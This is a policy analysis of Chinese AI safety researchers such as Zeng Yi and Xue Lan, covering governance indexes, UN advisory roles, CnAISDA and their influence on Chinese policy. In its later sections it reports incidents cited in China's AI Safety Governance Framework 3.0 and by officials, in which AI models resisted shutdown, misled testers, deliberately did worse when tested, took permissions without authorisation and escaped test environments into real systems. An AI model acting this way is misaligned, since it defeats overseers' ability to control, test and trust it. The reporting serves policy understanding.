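The index's closest measure of harm is its count of AI incidents. A country scores lower the more incidents it has, both in total and relative to its GDP. The data come from four public databases, including the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which recorded twice as many incidents in 2024 as in 2023. In the 2024 edition, the United States accounted for 67 per cent of the incidents involving the 14 countries and China for 9.3 per cent.

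The United States develops and uses a great deal of AI, so it should have more incidents than most countries. But the number recorded in a database of public reports also depends on how freely journalists and victims can speak and on which languages the compilers read. A government that suppressed news of an AI failure would improve its score, and because incidents carry so much weight, it could gain more that way than by passing a law. The published method does not grade incidents by severity.

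### Whether the group can judge China fairly

The group has reasons to favour China. A national science programme paid for both editions, and Beijing's science and technology commission helped pay for the second. Zeng is also scoring a system he helps to shape, since he sits on national committees for AI governance and ethics.

Some evidence suggests the group was fair. It put the United States first in 2024 and reported that China had only 2.5 per cent of the 14 countries' commercial data centres, which placed it ninth. In 2025 the group put China at the lower end for general readiness to govern. It uses mostly foreign data and publishes its method in enough detail for critics to find the problems described here.

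The selection of indicators is a more serious concern than false data. None of the 43 indicators directly covers a government's own misuse of AI, such as mass surveillance. The index does include the World Bank's ratings of the rule of law and of citizens' freedom to speak, but only as part of one indicator, which also covers human development and makes up about 4 per cent of the total score. China would probably score lower on an index that gave civil liberties more weight.

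The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai released its own index, the *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026), in July 2026. Although it was produced in China, the index ranked China behind the United States, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

### Outside users and a foreign alternative

The AGILE Index has received some attention abroad. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) presented it alongside indexes from Stanford, Oxford Insights and Tortoise Media. Its method seems to have received little detailed outside criticism, and it is unclear whether any government has changed a policy because of its score.

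The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), from a research centre based in South Africa, assesses the quality of government frameworks as well as their existence, and looks for evidence that governments have carried them out. It also covers the work of civil society groups. The index includes government abuse of AI too, though it acknowledges that a country responsible for serious violations may still score fairly well on the other measures.

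*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the South African index's methodology, states that the index does not directly assess whether governance measures achieve their aims. Zeng's group calls a quarter of its index "effectiveness", but that quarter largely measures attitudes and activity. The South African index also went through an independent statistical audit before publication. Neither AGILE edition describes such an audit, which could have tested how much China's rank depends on the weights. The AGILE Index is more useful for comparing governance with the size of a country's AI industry, because it measures both.

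### The group's other databases

AGILE has little coverage of catastrophic risk, although Zeng has warned about it for years. Its most relevant indicators count papers on AI safety and security and participation in international agreements such as the Bletchley Declaration. In February 2025, the group published a separate *Global Index for AI Safety*, with sections on national safety institutes, safety laws, research, international participation and the prevention of existential risks. That index also counts patents and publications, so a country could improve its score by producing more research without making any AI system safer.

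The 2018 project became a website where users can search AI principles by keyword or find passages with similar meanings. Search is a better use of the method than a ranking, because readers can read the passages and judge whether two documents agree.

Zeng also leads a network that collects examples of AI serving the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as better healthcare and clean water. The 2024 AGILE Index used this collection to score countries. The United States accounted for 43 per cent of the recorded cases, and China had a noticeably smaller share of the cases than of the research papers. The 2025 edition still counted papers but no longer counted cases.

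## Beijing researchers at the United Nations and in China's AI safety association

Besides scoring governments, Zeng Yi has spent years advising them, mostly through the United Nations. Since February 2025 he has also been one of the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. These posts give him and a few colleagues an audience of diplomats and safety officials, but almost no power over decisions.

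### A briefing on extinction

Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2023 and made AI one of its main events, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). On 18 July the Council held its first formal meeting on AI. The briefers were António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng, who appeared on screen. The British presidency had invited Zeng, while Ambassador Zhang Jun spoke for China.

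Zeng told the UN Security Council that he was giving his "personal view", according to the record of its *9381st meeting* (2023). The best-known parts of the speech are his warning of extinction and his remark that nobody has given superintelligence a reason to protect people. He said the nearer danger arose because people had found no way to stop AI from exploiting their weaknesses, and that a system that did so "would not even know what we mean by humans, death and life".

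This does not explain how anyone would die, but Zeng's warning against using AI in negotiations between countries suggests one way. He thought it might amplify deception and distrust. If two nuclear powers let AI systems draft their messages during a crisis, and each system had learned that exaggerated threats win concessions, the systems could lead their governments into a war that neither wanted. Fairly simple systems could cause such a catastrophe, although extinction is a much stronger claim.

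Zeng wanted people to make every final decision about nuclear weapons and to keep effective control of all weapons that use AI. He added that this control fails if an operator has to take in more information than a person can handle. He also suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI, peace and security, because experts might reach agreement more easily than diplomats.

Zhang Jun thanked Zeng and raised concerns about privacy, false information, inequality, lost jobs and misuse by terrorists, but did not mention extinction. He came closest to Zeng on loss of control, saying that AI must not run away from people "like a wild horse" and that people must be able to pause it at critical moments. He also criticised countries that form "exclusive small clubs" to hold back others' technology, a complaint Zeng did not make.

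Zhang did not take up the working group either, though he thought the Council could study the use of AI in conflicts. Brazil's representative preferred to hold any long-term discussion in the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. The Swiss representative quoted Zeng's statement that AI should never pretend to be human.

### Advisory seats, and a panel without Beijing

Zeng had already worked for two UN agencies. He was one of the experts who drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which its member states adopted in 2021. Governments could refuse the wording he proposed, as some did with "harmonious symbiosis". He also belonged to a World Health Organization group on the ethics of AI in health, which dealt mainly with patients and hospitals and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

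Guterres then appointed him to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, had its clearest result in August 2025, when the General Assembly set up the independent scientific panel on AI that the report recommended, along with a regular dialogue between governments. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel a direct product of the advisory body's work. It is hard to tell how much of that work was Zeng's, since 39 people shared the report.

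Zeng did not get a seat on the new panel. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, for a term ending in February 2029. Guterres says in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. The members serve in a personal capacity and will publish a yearly assessment of AI's capabilities and risks.

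China and the United States each have two members on the United Nations' AI panel, and no country has more. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Song Haitao and Wang Jian as the Chinese members. Song works at Shanghai institutions (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*). Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, directs Zhejiang Lab, which is outside Beijing. He recorded a podcast with Huang Tiejun at BAAI's 2026 conference, but nobody from BAAI, CASIA or any other Beijing institution is on the panel.

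Beijing's researchers now have to influence the UN's main scientific assessment of AI from outside. This matters less for catastrophic risk, because Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, is unlikely to neglect the subject. It is unclear whether Zeng was a candidate.

### The contest to be China's safety institute

Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023, and several Chinese groups soon wanted to found a counterpart. Zeng moved early, announcing a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, the same month a panel at BAAI's conference discussed creating a counterpart. That September he became head of the new Beijing-AISI. Shanghai had created its own body, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute, as Singer and colleagues found.

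The competitors had reason to think the winner might gain real authority. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership had called for a system to supervise AI safety, and according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, many observers expected an institute that would test frontier models.

Zeng also gave a talk at the United Nations in September 2024, where one of his slides presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. That is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, although CnAISDA was not officially announced until five months later. Either Zeng already knew what the national body would be called, or its founders later chose a name he was using. Either way, he was closer to the project than the failure of his own network suggests.

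The founders presented CnAISDA in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. I-AIIG, the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan heads, hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Some accounts wrongly give the date as June 2025, perhaps because Singer and colleagues published the first detailed study of the association that month.

CnAISDA has eight founding members, six of them in Beijing. They appear in I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

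| Member | City | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Beijing | The network's address, most of its best-known experts |
| Peking University | Beijing | Research on alignment |
| BAAI | Beijing | Open models, FlagEval, contacts with foreign scientists |
| CASIA | Beijing | Zeng's group and its safety tests |
| CAICT | Beijing | Model tests and standards, under the industry ministry |
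| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Beijing | Support for industry associations, also under the industry ministry |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | Tests for frontier risks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Shanghai | Co-host of the Paris launch |

CCID's inclusion surprised Singer and colleagues because CCID has done little work on AI and also serves the military industry. They suggest it may represent economic development interests among the many safety researchers, or may simply provide administrative help, as it does for China's semiconductor association.

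CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, which spared the government from choosing one winner, but its members are far from equal. Its address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua. AI Frontiers names seven of CnAISDA's leaders, four of them from Tsinghua: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, the computer scientist Xu Wei and the former diplomat Fu Ying. The others are Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT and Zeng.

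None of the seven leaders is from BAAI, although it is a founding member. Two of them, Zeng and Wei, are the director and deputy director of Beijing-AISI, which is not a founding member. The US added BAAI to the Entity List a month after the Paris launch, so the listing cannot explain why Tsinghua was at the centre from the start.

### An institute without inspectors

CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks about AI safety. It is not required to test models, and AI Frontiers found that it had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 full-time staff.

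CnAISDA's link to the government is vague, perhaps deliberately. Fu wrote that the network had "government support" but did not name a department. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning ministry, has since confirmed publicly that the government backs it. Backing can mean anything from permission to instructions, and no published document sets out what CnAISDA may promise on China's behalf.

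If a foreign safety institute found that a new Chinese model gives reliable help with a biological weapon, it could call CnAISDA, and somebody at Tsinghua would probably know the developer and the right official. Before 2025, the institute would have had to guess whom to call. But CnAISDA could not run its own test to confirm the finding or order the developer to withdraw the model. It would have to ask a member such as CAICT to run the test and a regulator to act, and if the model was open, people would be downloading it in the meantime.

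Individual members can do more than the network. Singapore, for example, has worked with BAAI on red-teaming.

The document that CnAISDA brought to Paris proposes a global system in which the United Nations is the central platform and safety institutes share what they learn about common risks. The proposal is ambitious relative to CnAISDA's resources. China usually prefers to discuss AI governance at the UN, so giving the institutes a large role was a concession to the way other countries already worked.

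The English version is firmer than the Chinese one on early warning. In English, the network wants scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The IDAIS scientists had proposed such thresholds in Venice.

Both texts also call for ways to restrain dangerous models. The English refers to their "proliferation", while the Chinese uses *fenfa*, the ordinary word for distribution. Publishing an open model is a way of distributing it, so this clause is directly relevant to BAAI and many Chinese companies. Fu defended open models in the *South China Morning Post* that week. She accepted that criminals can misuse them more easily but argued, against Bengio, that people can find problems faster when they can inspect the model.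 Her argument doesn't cover what should happen when people find a problem in a model that thousands have already copied.

### From Paris to Shanghai

CnAISDA has been most active at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In July 2025 it held panels there on global governance and on "The Harmonious Future of AI and Humanity", a title that resembles Zeng's own language. It also reissued a set of voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024, adding slightly more about frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, the best-known original signatory, did not sign the new version, and CnAISDA could not make companies sign or comply.

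On 18 July 2026 it organised a closed meeting in Shanghai on testing frontier models and protecting critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Yao sorted the dangers into misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably a decline in people's own thinking. He also presented Tsinghua's progress on automated safety tests. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a model for rating how mature a developer's safety work is.

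These subjects are more technical than those of the Paris launch. One discussion was about whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. This would let a developer use a test result from one country in another, but it would require a great deal of trust in the testers, which such meetings might help to build. But the work presented was from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, and I-AIIG mentions no tests by CnAISDA itself in its account. Neither BAAI nor CASIA was among the hosts or named speakers.

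I-AIIG wrote afterwards that CnAISDA, "representing China", would continue its exchanges with foreign institutes. This is a bolder claim than Fu's "government support", but it comes from the network's own hub at Tsinghua and is weaker evidence than a ministry's mandate would be.

### Scientific reports and a network with Cambridge

Britain also launched the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit. Bengio leads the report, which reviews the evidence on advanced AI. Zeng sat on the expert advisory panel for the 2025 edition, whose members were nominated by governments and international organisations. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write the report. Their participation makes it harder for Chinese officials to dismiss the findings as a Western view. Advisers can comment on drafts but don't have to agree with every sentence,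 so the report doesn't necessarily reflect Zeng's opinions.

Zeng had more control over a study for the World Internet Conference, which he led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Zeng, Wang and colleagues worked with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and foreign universities, as well as Bu Yuyan of BAAI. They reviewed how other international bodies work and, as Zeng usually does, put the UN at the centre of their plan. They also called export controls a "zero-sum game" and wrote of a "community with a shared future for humankind", one of Xi Jinping's main foreign policy slogans. Much of the text reads like a Chinese ministry document, although it also has a section on preventing major global risks.

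AIR Net, the research network that the two men opened in November 2025, is also close to Chinese institutions. Its sponsor is an alliance of scientific organisations from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign investment and infrastructure. AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) lists 30 expert members besides the two chairs, 22 of whom work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong. They include Wei Kai and Feifei Zhao, who worked with Zeng on super co-alignment. The paper lists no members from BAAI or from American universities or AI companies.

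Under the founding statement, researchers should warn of risks and turn their findings into policy proposals, while remaining "neutral, responsible, and long-term" in their outlook. The statement does not mention extinction or loss of control. Both chairs have worked on those subjects for years, so they probably chose language that all the members and the sponsor could accept. Such compromise is a drawback of broad networks, and it makes AIR Net's statements less revealing of Zeng's fears than his own speeches.

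### An evening on Capitol Hill

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited Zeng and Xue to discuss existential risk with two scientists based in North America, Max Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Tsinghua dates the event to 30 April, while Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) places it on the evening of 29 April in Washington, which was the next morning in Beijing. Zeng and Xue joined online, and the 75-minute discussion was livestreamed from the Capitol.

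Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including scientists from China, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together. Fox News correctly reported that Xue chairs a governance committee backed by China's science ministry and that Zeng has ties to it. American viewers were entitled to know this, but it doesn't show that Xue's and Zeng's warnings were false, especially as Tegmark and Krueger gave similar ones without any such ties. Responsible Statecraft reported that Krueger compared building superintelligence to "summoning an alien species".

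In I-AIIG's transcript, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Sanders asked Xue whether the world had come together on AI as it had on nuclear war and pandemics. Xue answered that the efforts were fragmented because people cannot see the risks clearly in advance, the technology changes faster than the rules, and rivalry keeps the main AI countries apart.

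He also rejected the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. He argued that the contest is among companies, and that firms from other countries might one day lead. That is possible, but the leading companies are now mostly American and Chinese, and both governments want theirs to win. He argued more convincingly that the two countries share an interest in safety even as rivals. He suggested that they work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency procedures.

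Asked about China's rules, Xue said that the government prefers to act quickly with incomplete rules and correct them later, and to avoid heavy punishment where a nudge would do. He admitted that the system still has "weaknesses and problems". Learning from mistakes is a sensible way to regulate chatbots but a poor way to handle a catastrophe that could happen only once. The transcript does not show Sanders pressing him on this.

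The meeting had some effect on American politics. On 11 May, before talks between Trump and Xi, Sanders cited the scientists' warnings in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* and urged both leaders to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines". The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 had wanted much the same, but Sanders, like Xue and Zeng, could not commit his government to it.

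### Spokesmen or tolerated scientists

In these appearances, the scientists can be seen as speaking for China. Xue explained Chinese policy to a US senator much as an official would. Zeng sits on national committees, and both men help lead a network that claims to represent the country. Their preference for the UN also matches the government's. In July 2026 Zeng told a Beijing seminar that the UN was "uniquely positioned" to be the central platform for AI safety, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global*. Two months later the foreign ministry again backed a leading role for the UN, ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported.

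This reading is harder to apply to the risk of extinction. Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They also plan for loss of control, and in September 2026 the foreign ministry spoke of stopping AI from "getting out of control". But when American AI leaders called for slower development that month, China Daily described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter, which a government spokesman would not have done.

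The other reading, that the state tolerates these scientists because they are useful abroad, explains more. China's government can join discussions that might otherwise go on without it, and it gets credit for taking the danger seriously. It need not adopt the scientists' recommendations, since it can always say that Zeng is giving a personal view. The scientists get permission to travel, meet foreign colleagues and use strong language. Singer and colleagues similarly think the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a part in global discussions, though they regard the experts' own concern as genuine.

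"Tolerate" may still be too weak a word for some of them, since Fu spent her career in the foreign ministry and Xue advises the State Council. Zeng's position is more independent. His group published a ByteDance model's very poor safety results, but left mass surveillance out of the AGILE Index. He seems free to embarrass a Chinese company and to predict disaster for humanity, but much less free to criticise what the Chinese state does with AI.

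A foreign official should therefore pay attention to the role each person is speaking in. Zeng's warnings about superintelligence are good evidence of what a leading Chinese scientist believes and is allowed to say. To learn what China would accept in a treaty, the official would do better to listen to Zhang Jun's successors and ask CnAISDA's leaders which ministry has approved their proposals.

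## Whether these researchers shape Chinese government policy

Zeng Yi and his colleagues can get a hearing from diplomats and safety officials, but they influence policy only if the government writes or does something it otherwise would not have. The government does not publish its deliberations, so outsiders have to judge from indirect evidence.

The best evidence of influence would be a record that a researcher drafted an official text. A seat on the committee that wrote it is weaker evidence, because a member may have said little or been overruled. Shared wording can be persuasive if the phrase is unusual, but "safe, reliable and controllable" doesn't show influence, because the State Council was already using those words in 2017.

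When a researcher takes a position before the government does, the timing alone is very weak evidence of influence. In July 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that people must make every final decision about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, as MIRI notes in its collection of Chinese statements, Xi Jinping publicly agreed with Joe Biden that AI should not control such weapons. Xi was negotiating with an American president, which explains the agreement much better than Zeng's speech sixteen months earlier.

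### The national principles of June 2019

On 17 June 2019, 23 days after BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles, a national expert committee that advises the science ministry issued eight principles of its own. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the committee. Singer and colleagues listed Zeng as a member in 2025. Zeng and Huang Tiejun, then BAAI's president, were probably members in 2019, though Huang's membership is harder to confirm.

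The table compares the Beijing text with the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), using the English translation in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

| Subject | Beijing AI Principles | National principles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Keep improving maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability | Keep improving transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability |
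| Personal data | Let people withdraw their data | Improve ways to authorise and revoke the use of data |
| Monopoly | Support open platforms so that nobody monopolises data | Avoid monopolies of data and platforms |
| People and machines | "Optimizing Symbiosis" | "Human-machine harmony" |
| Competition | Avoid a "malicious AI race" | Encourage "open and orderly competition" |
| Long term | Research the risks of general AI and superintelligence | Research the risks of "increasingly advanced AI" |

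The clauses on the long term are the closest match. Both call for continuing research on future risks, so that AI always benefits society. China's leaders did not usually discuss the long term this way in those years, so a scientist probably suggested this clause. But the national committee left out superintelligence and the warning about a malicious race, and "increasingly advanced AI" could mean just the next version of existing products, such as facial recognition software. The committee added points that matter more to a government, such as "societal security" and respect for each country's own way of governing AI.

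Most of the other similarities are weak evidence. Privacy and reliability were standard subjects for AI principles by 2019, so two groups could have written similar clauses independently. "Harmony" is closer to Zeng's vocabulary, but Chinese officials often use the word too.

It is also unclear which text came first. The national committee almost certainly started work before BAAI's event, because agreeing on eight principles would take more than 23 days. Zeng could have carried ideas from the national draft into the Beijing one as easily as the other way round. Either way, a committee member who had just led the drafting of a similar document was well placed to be heard. Zeng and BAAI are more likely to have influenced the national principles than any of the other three official texts examined here. The national principles are also among the least demanding of the four, with no penalties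 and no body to check compliance.

### The ethical norms of 2021

In 2021 Xue's committee published a second document, the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. Singer and colleagues think concern about catastrophic risk first became significant in Chinese policy with this text, because it includes a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

This is firmer than the 2019 wording, which only asked for steady improvement, because "always" rules out even a temporary loss of control. The norms still depend on developers' willingness to follow them.

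Zeng can claim some credit for the phrase because he sat on the committee. Huang was also writing about the subject that year, but Xue has a stronger claim than either because he chaired the committee. Permanent human control is also hard to reconcile with Zeng's most distinctive idea, that people and superintelligent machines should eventually write their society's laws together. If he had drafted the norms alone, they would probably have been more favorable to machines.

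### The Party decision of July 2024

The Communist Party's leaders set out their economic and social plans for the next five years at the Third Plenum, a meeting in July 2024. Their decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision carries far more authority than anything an expert committee can publish, so a researcher who got that goal included would have real influence.

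The Party did not specify which risks it meant, and the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. It listed the goal alongside other matters of public safety, such as pandemics and cybersecurity. According to Singer and colleagues, the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. That is much closer to Zeng's concerns, but it was one provincial official's interpretation.

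The only evidence that the Beijing researchers influenced the decision is timing. The panel at BAAI's conference discussed a Chinese safety institute in June 2024, which was very probably too late to affect the decision, since decisions of this kind take months to prepare. The March 2024 dialogue on red lines came earlier, but nobody has shown that any of the officials who attended worked on the decision.

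Later events are also weak evidence that these researchers shape policy. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that with CnAISDA, China had so far created "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Regulators have since built more of the supervision system themselves. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the planning ministry and the industry ministry told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Their guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave final decisions to users. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to a September 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

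### The Framework's path from speculation to incidents

The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with catastrophic risk more directly than the other texts. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and has updated it every September since 2024. The framework is not law, but regulators can measure a company against it, as the law professor Wen Yuheng explained in a state television interview, Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He thought companies could also win customers' trust by following it.

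The table shows how TC260 has described loss of control over time. The first two entries are based on the same Reuters report, as published in The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper.

| Version | Released | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a governing principle |
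| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Some existing models have resisted shutdown, misled testers and broken into outside systems |

The 2024 scenario overlaps with two of the Beijing red lines, on self-replication and power seeking, which the IDAIS scientists had published six months earlier. Self-awareness is not among the red lines, and is closer to the concern in the 2021 paper by Huang and his colleagues, who feared a consciousness that people could not control.

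The resemblance suggests that the researchers had some influence, but all these ideas were common in foreign writing on AI risk, where officials could have found them. TC260 also had a diplomatic reason to write the document. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a publication of a European project on Chinese standards, the committee wrote the document to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. China's foreign ministry had announced that initiative in October 2023, before the Beijing dialogue.

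The second version gave more weight to the danger. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, its new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including "AI breaking loose". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the document as a guide to what Chinese technical experts and policy advisers think. In it they saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models, alongside the Party's continuing attention to online content. The experts had evidently persuaded TC260 on some points, but Sheehan and Singer were describing a national community that includes more than the Beijing researchers.

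TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of this behaviour as a flaw of present models. It says that a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions in order to finish a task. A separate box describes incidents from industry reports in which some models disabled their shutdown scripts, some deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and others broke out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. The last of these sounds very much like the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

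The drafters, a standards committee under China's internet censor, also warn in their preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may not be able to foresee or control how fast it changes. BAAI, which helped host the red lines meeting, had been less cautious in print three months earlier, when it publicised only enthusiasm for self-improving AI.

### Who wrote the Framework

TC260 organised a large group to write version 3.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two members, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's own data and technology centre, and mentions other institutes and companies. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, from the South Korean news site OhmyNews, puts the total at 26 organisations but doesn't list them. For version 2.0, Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) also mentions research organisations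 and leading companies without naming any.

It is therefore unclear whether BAAI, CASIA or Beijing-AISI took part. The 2026 document has a page of acknowledgements, and a name there would be better evidence than similar wording. It would not show how much an institution contributed, since any of the 26 organisations involved might have written a chapter or only corrected a definition.

State media turned to the regulator's institutes to explain the result. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), staff from the two organisations that Xinhua named discussed how to test AI systems. Wang Zhiwei, of the data and technology centre, said China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Zeng's group tests safeguards, so it could help with the last of these, but Wang did not mention the group.

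Zeng has ways to reach the regulator. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the study he led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, lists a contributor from the China Internet Network Information Center, which the Cyberspace Administration oversees. A shared author list shows that people know each other, and officials often take advice from people they know, but it doesn't show that Zeng advised the regulator on the Framework.

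### The case for influence

Singer and colleagues make the best argument that Chinese safety researchers have affected their leaders' thinking. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, the Party's Politburo held a study session on AI, its second ever on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think this suggests that the people behind CnAISDA "may be influencing" the leadership. They add that academics are among the main people who spread policy ideas in China, and that many advise senior officials.

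Xi was even clearer on 17 July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that, with AI advancing so quickly, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that "AI is always under human control". MIRI wants governments to cooperate against superintelligence, so its list of such quotations leaves out less encouraging ones, but it quotes this speech at length.

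Xi's last phrase is almost identical in English to the one that Xue's committee of academics published in 2021, five years before Xi said it in public. This is the most impressive trace any of these researchers has left. Officials had plenty of time to pick up the phrase in between, and they may not have known where it came from. Advisers often influence policy this way, without being credited.

The speech in turn explains much of the third Framework. TC260's principle on loss of control contains the same list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, followed by the same promise of human control. The drafters were repeating what the president had said two months earlier, so they did not need a scientist to suggest it. Xi had also borrowed from the standards writers when he spoke of AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks", categories that TC260 uses to organise the Framework. The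 regulator's technical staff therefore seem able to get their ideas to the top leadership, and a researcher who wanted to change policy might do better by persuading them than by addressing the UN.

### Growth, censorship and better-connected rivals

One reason to doubt that safety researchers shape policy is that they have to compete for the government's attention with people who can promise it growth. In the Framework's 2026 edition, TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" and proposes regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products and make mistakes under supervision. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, the company's head had met both the premier and Xi, according to Singer and colleagues.

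China's early AI rules dealt mainly with what people could read and see. Regulators issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and chatbots in 2023. The safety tests in the 2023 rules were mostly meant to prevent politically sensitive answers. The researchers had already warned publicly about losing control of AI, but their warnings had little visible effect on these rules.

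In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting partners to build a safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists six subjects, with "content safety" still first, followed by "value alignment", robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre complained that existing frameworks were inadequate. BAAI and Zeng's group both had large sets of tests by then, so the centre evidently did not regard either set as the national benchmark.

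Some of what the government calls AI safety has little to do with the researchers' fears. TC260 lists foreign export controls as an AI safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. BAAI has experienced this problem itself, but the government had reason to list it regardless of BAAI's warnings about catastrophe.

Other advisers are also closer to China's leadership. Xue advises the State Council, Fu Ying was a vice minister, and Xi wrote Andrew Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. All three are at Tsinghua. The industry ministry's institutes have the advantage of already being part of the government. In July 2025, the ministry's think tank CAICT led the launch of CnAISDA's safety commitments for Chinese companies, with Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, according to ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The article did not list BAAI or CASIA among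 them, though both are founding members of the network.

Those commitments show how an idea can reach China without BAAI's help. AI companies from several countries had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set risk thresholds at which they would act. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed, and by December an industry alliance under CAICT had written a domestic version. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul promises had kept them, so even an idea that officials adopt may change very little.

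### What the foreign incidents explain

What American AI systems did in 2026 may have made officials more worried, regardless of what Chinese scientists told them. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned the same month that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He was more concerned about a rival using AI as a weapon than about AI escaping human control, but both are reasons to tighten the rules.

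The incidents explain the third Framework well, since it describes them, but they cannot explain the first, which raised the possibility of AI competing with people for control almost two years earlier, when that was still speculation. Chinese scientists who had spent years writing about this scenario are an obvious possible source, but foreign reports and the Bletchley summit are just as plausible.

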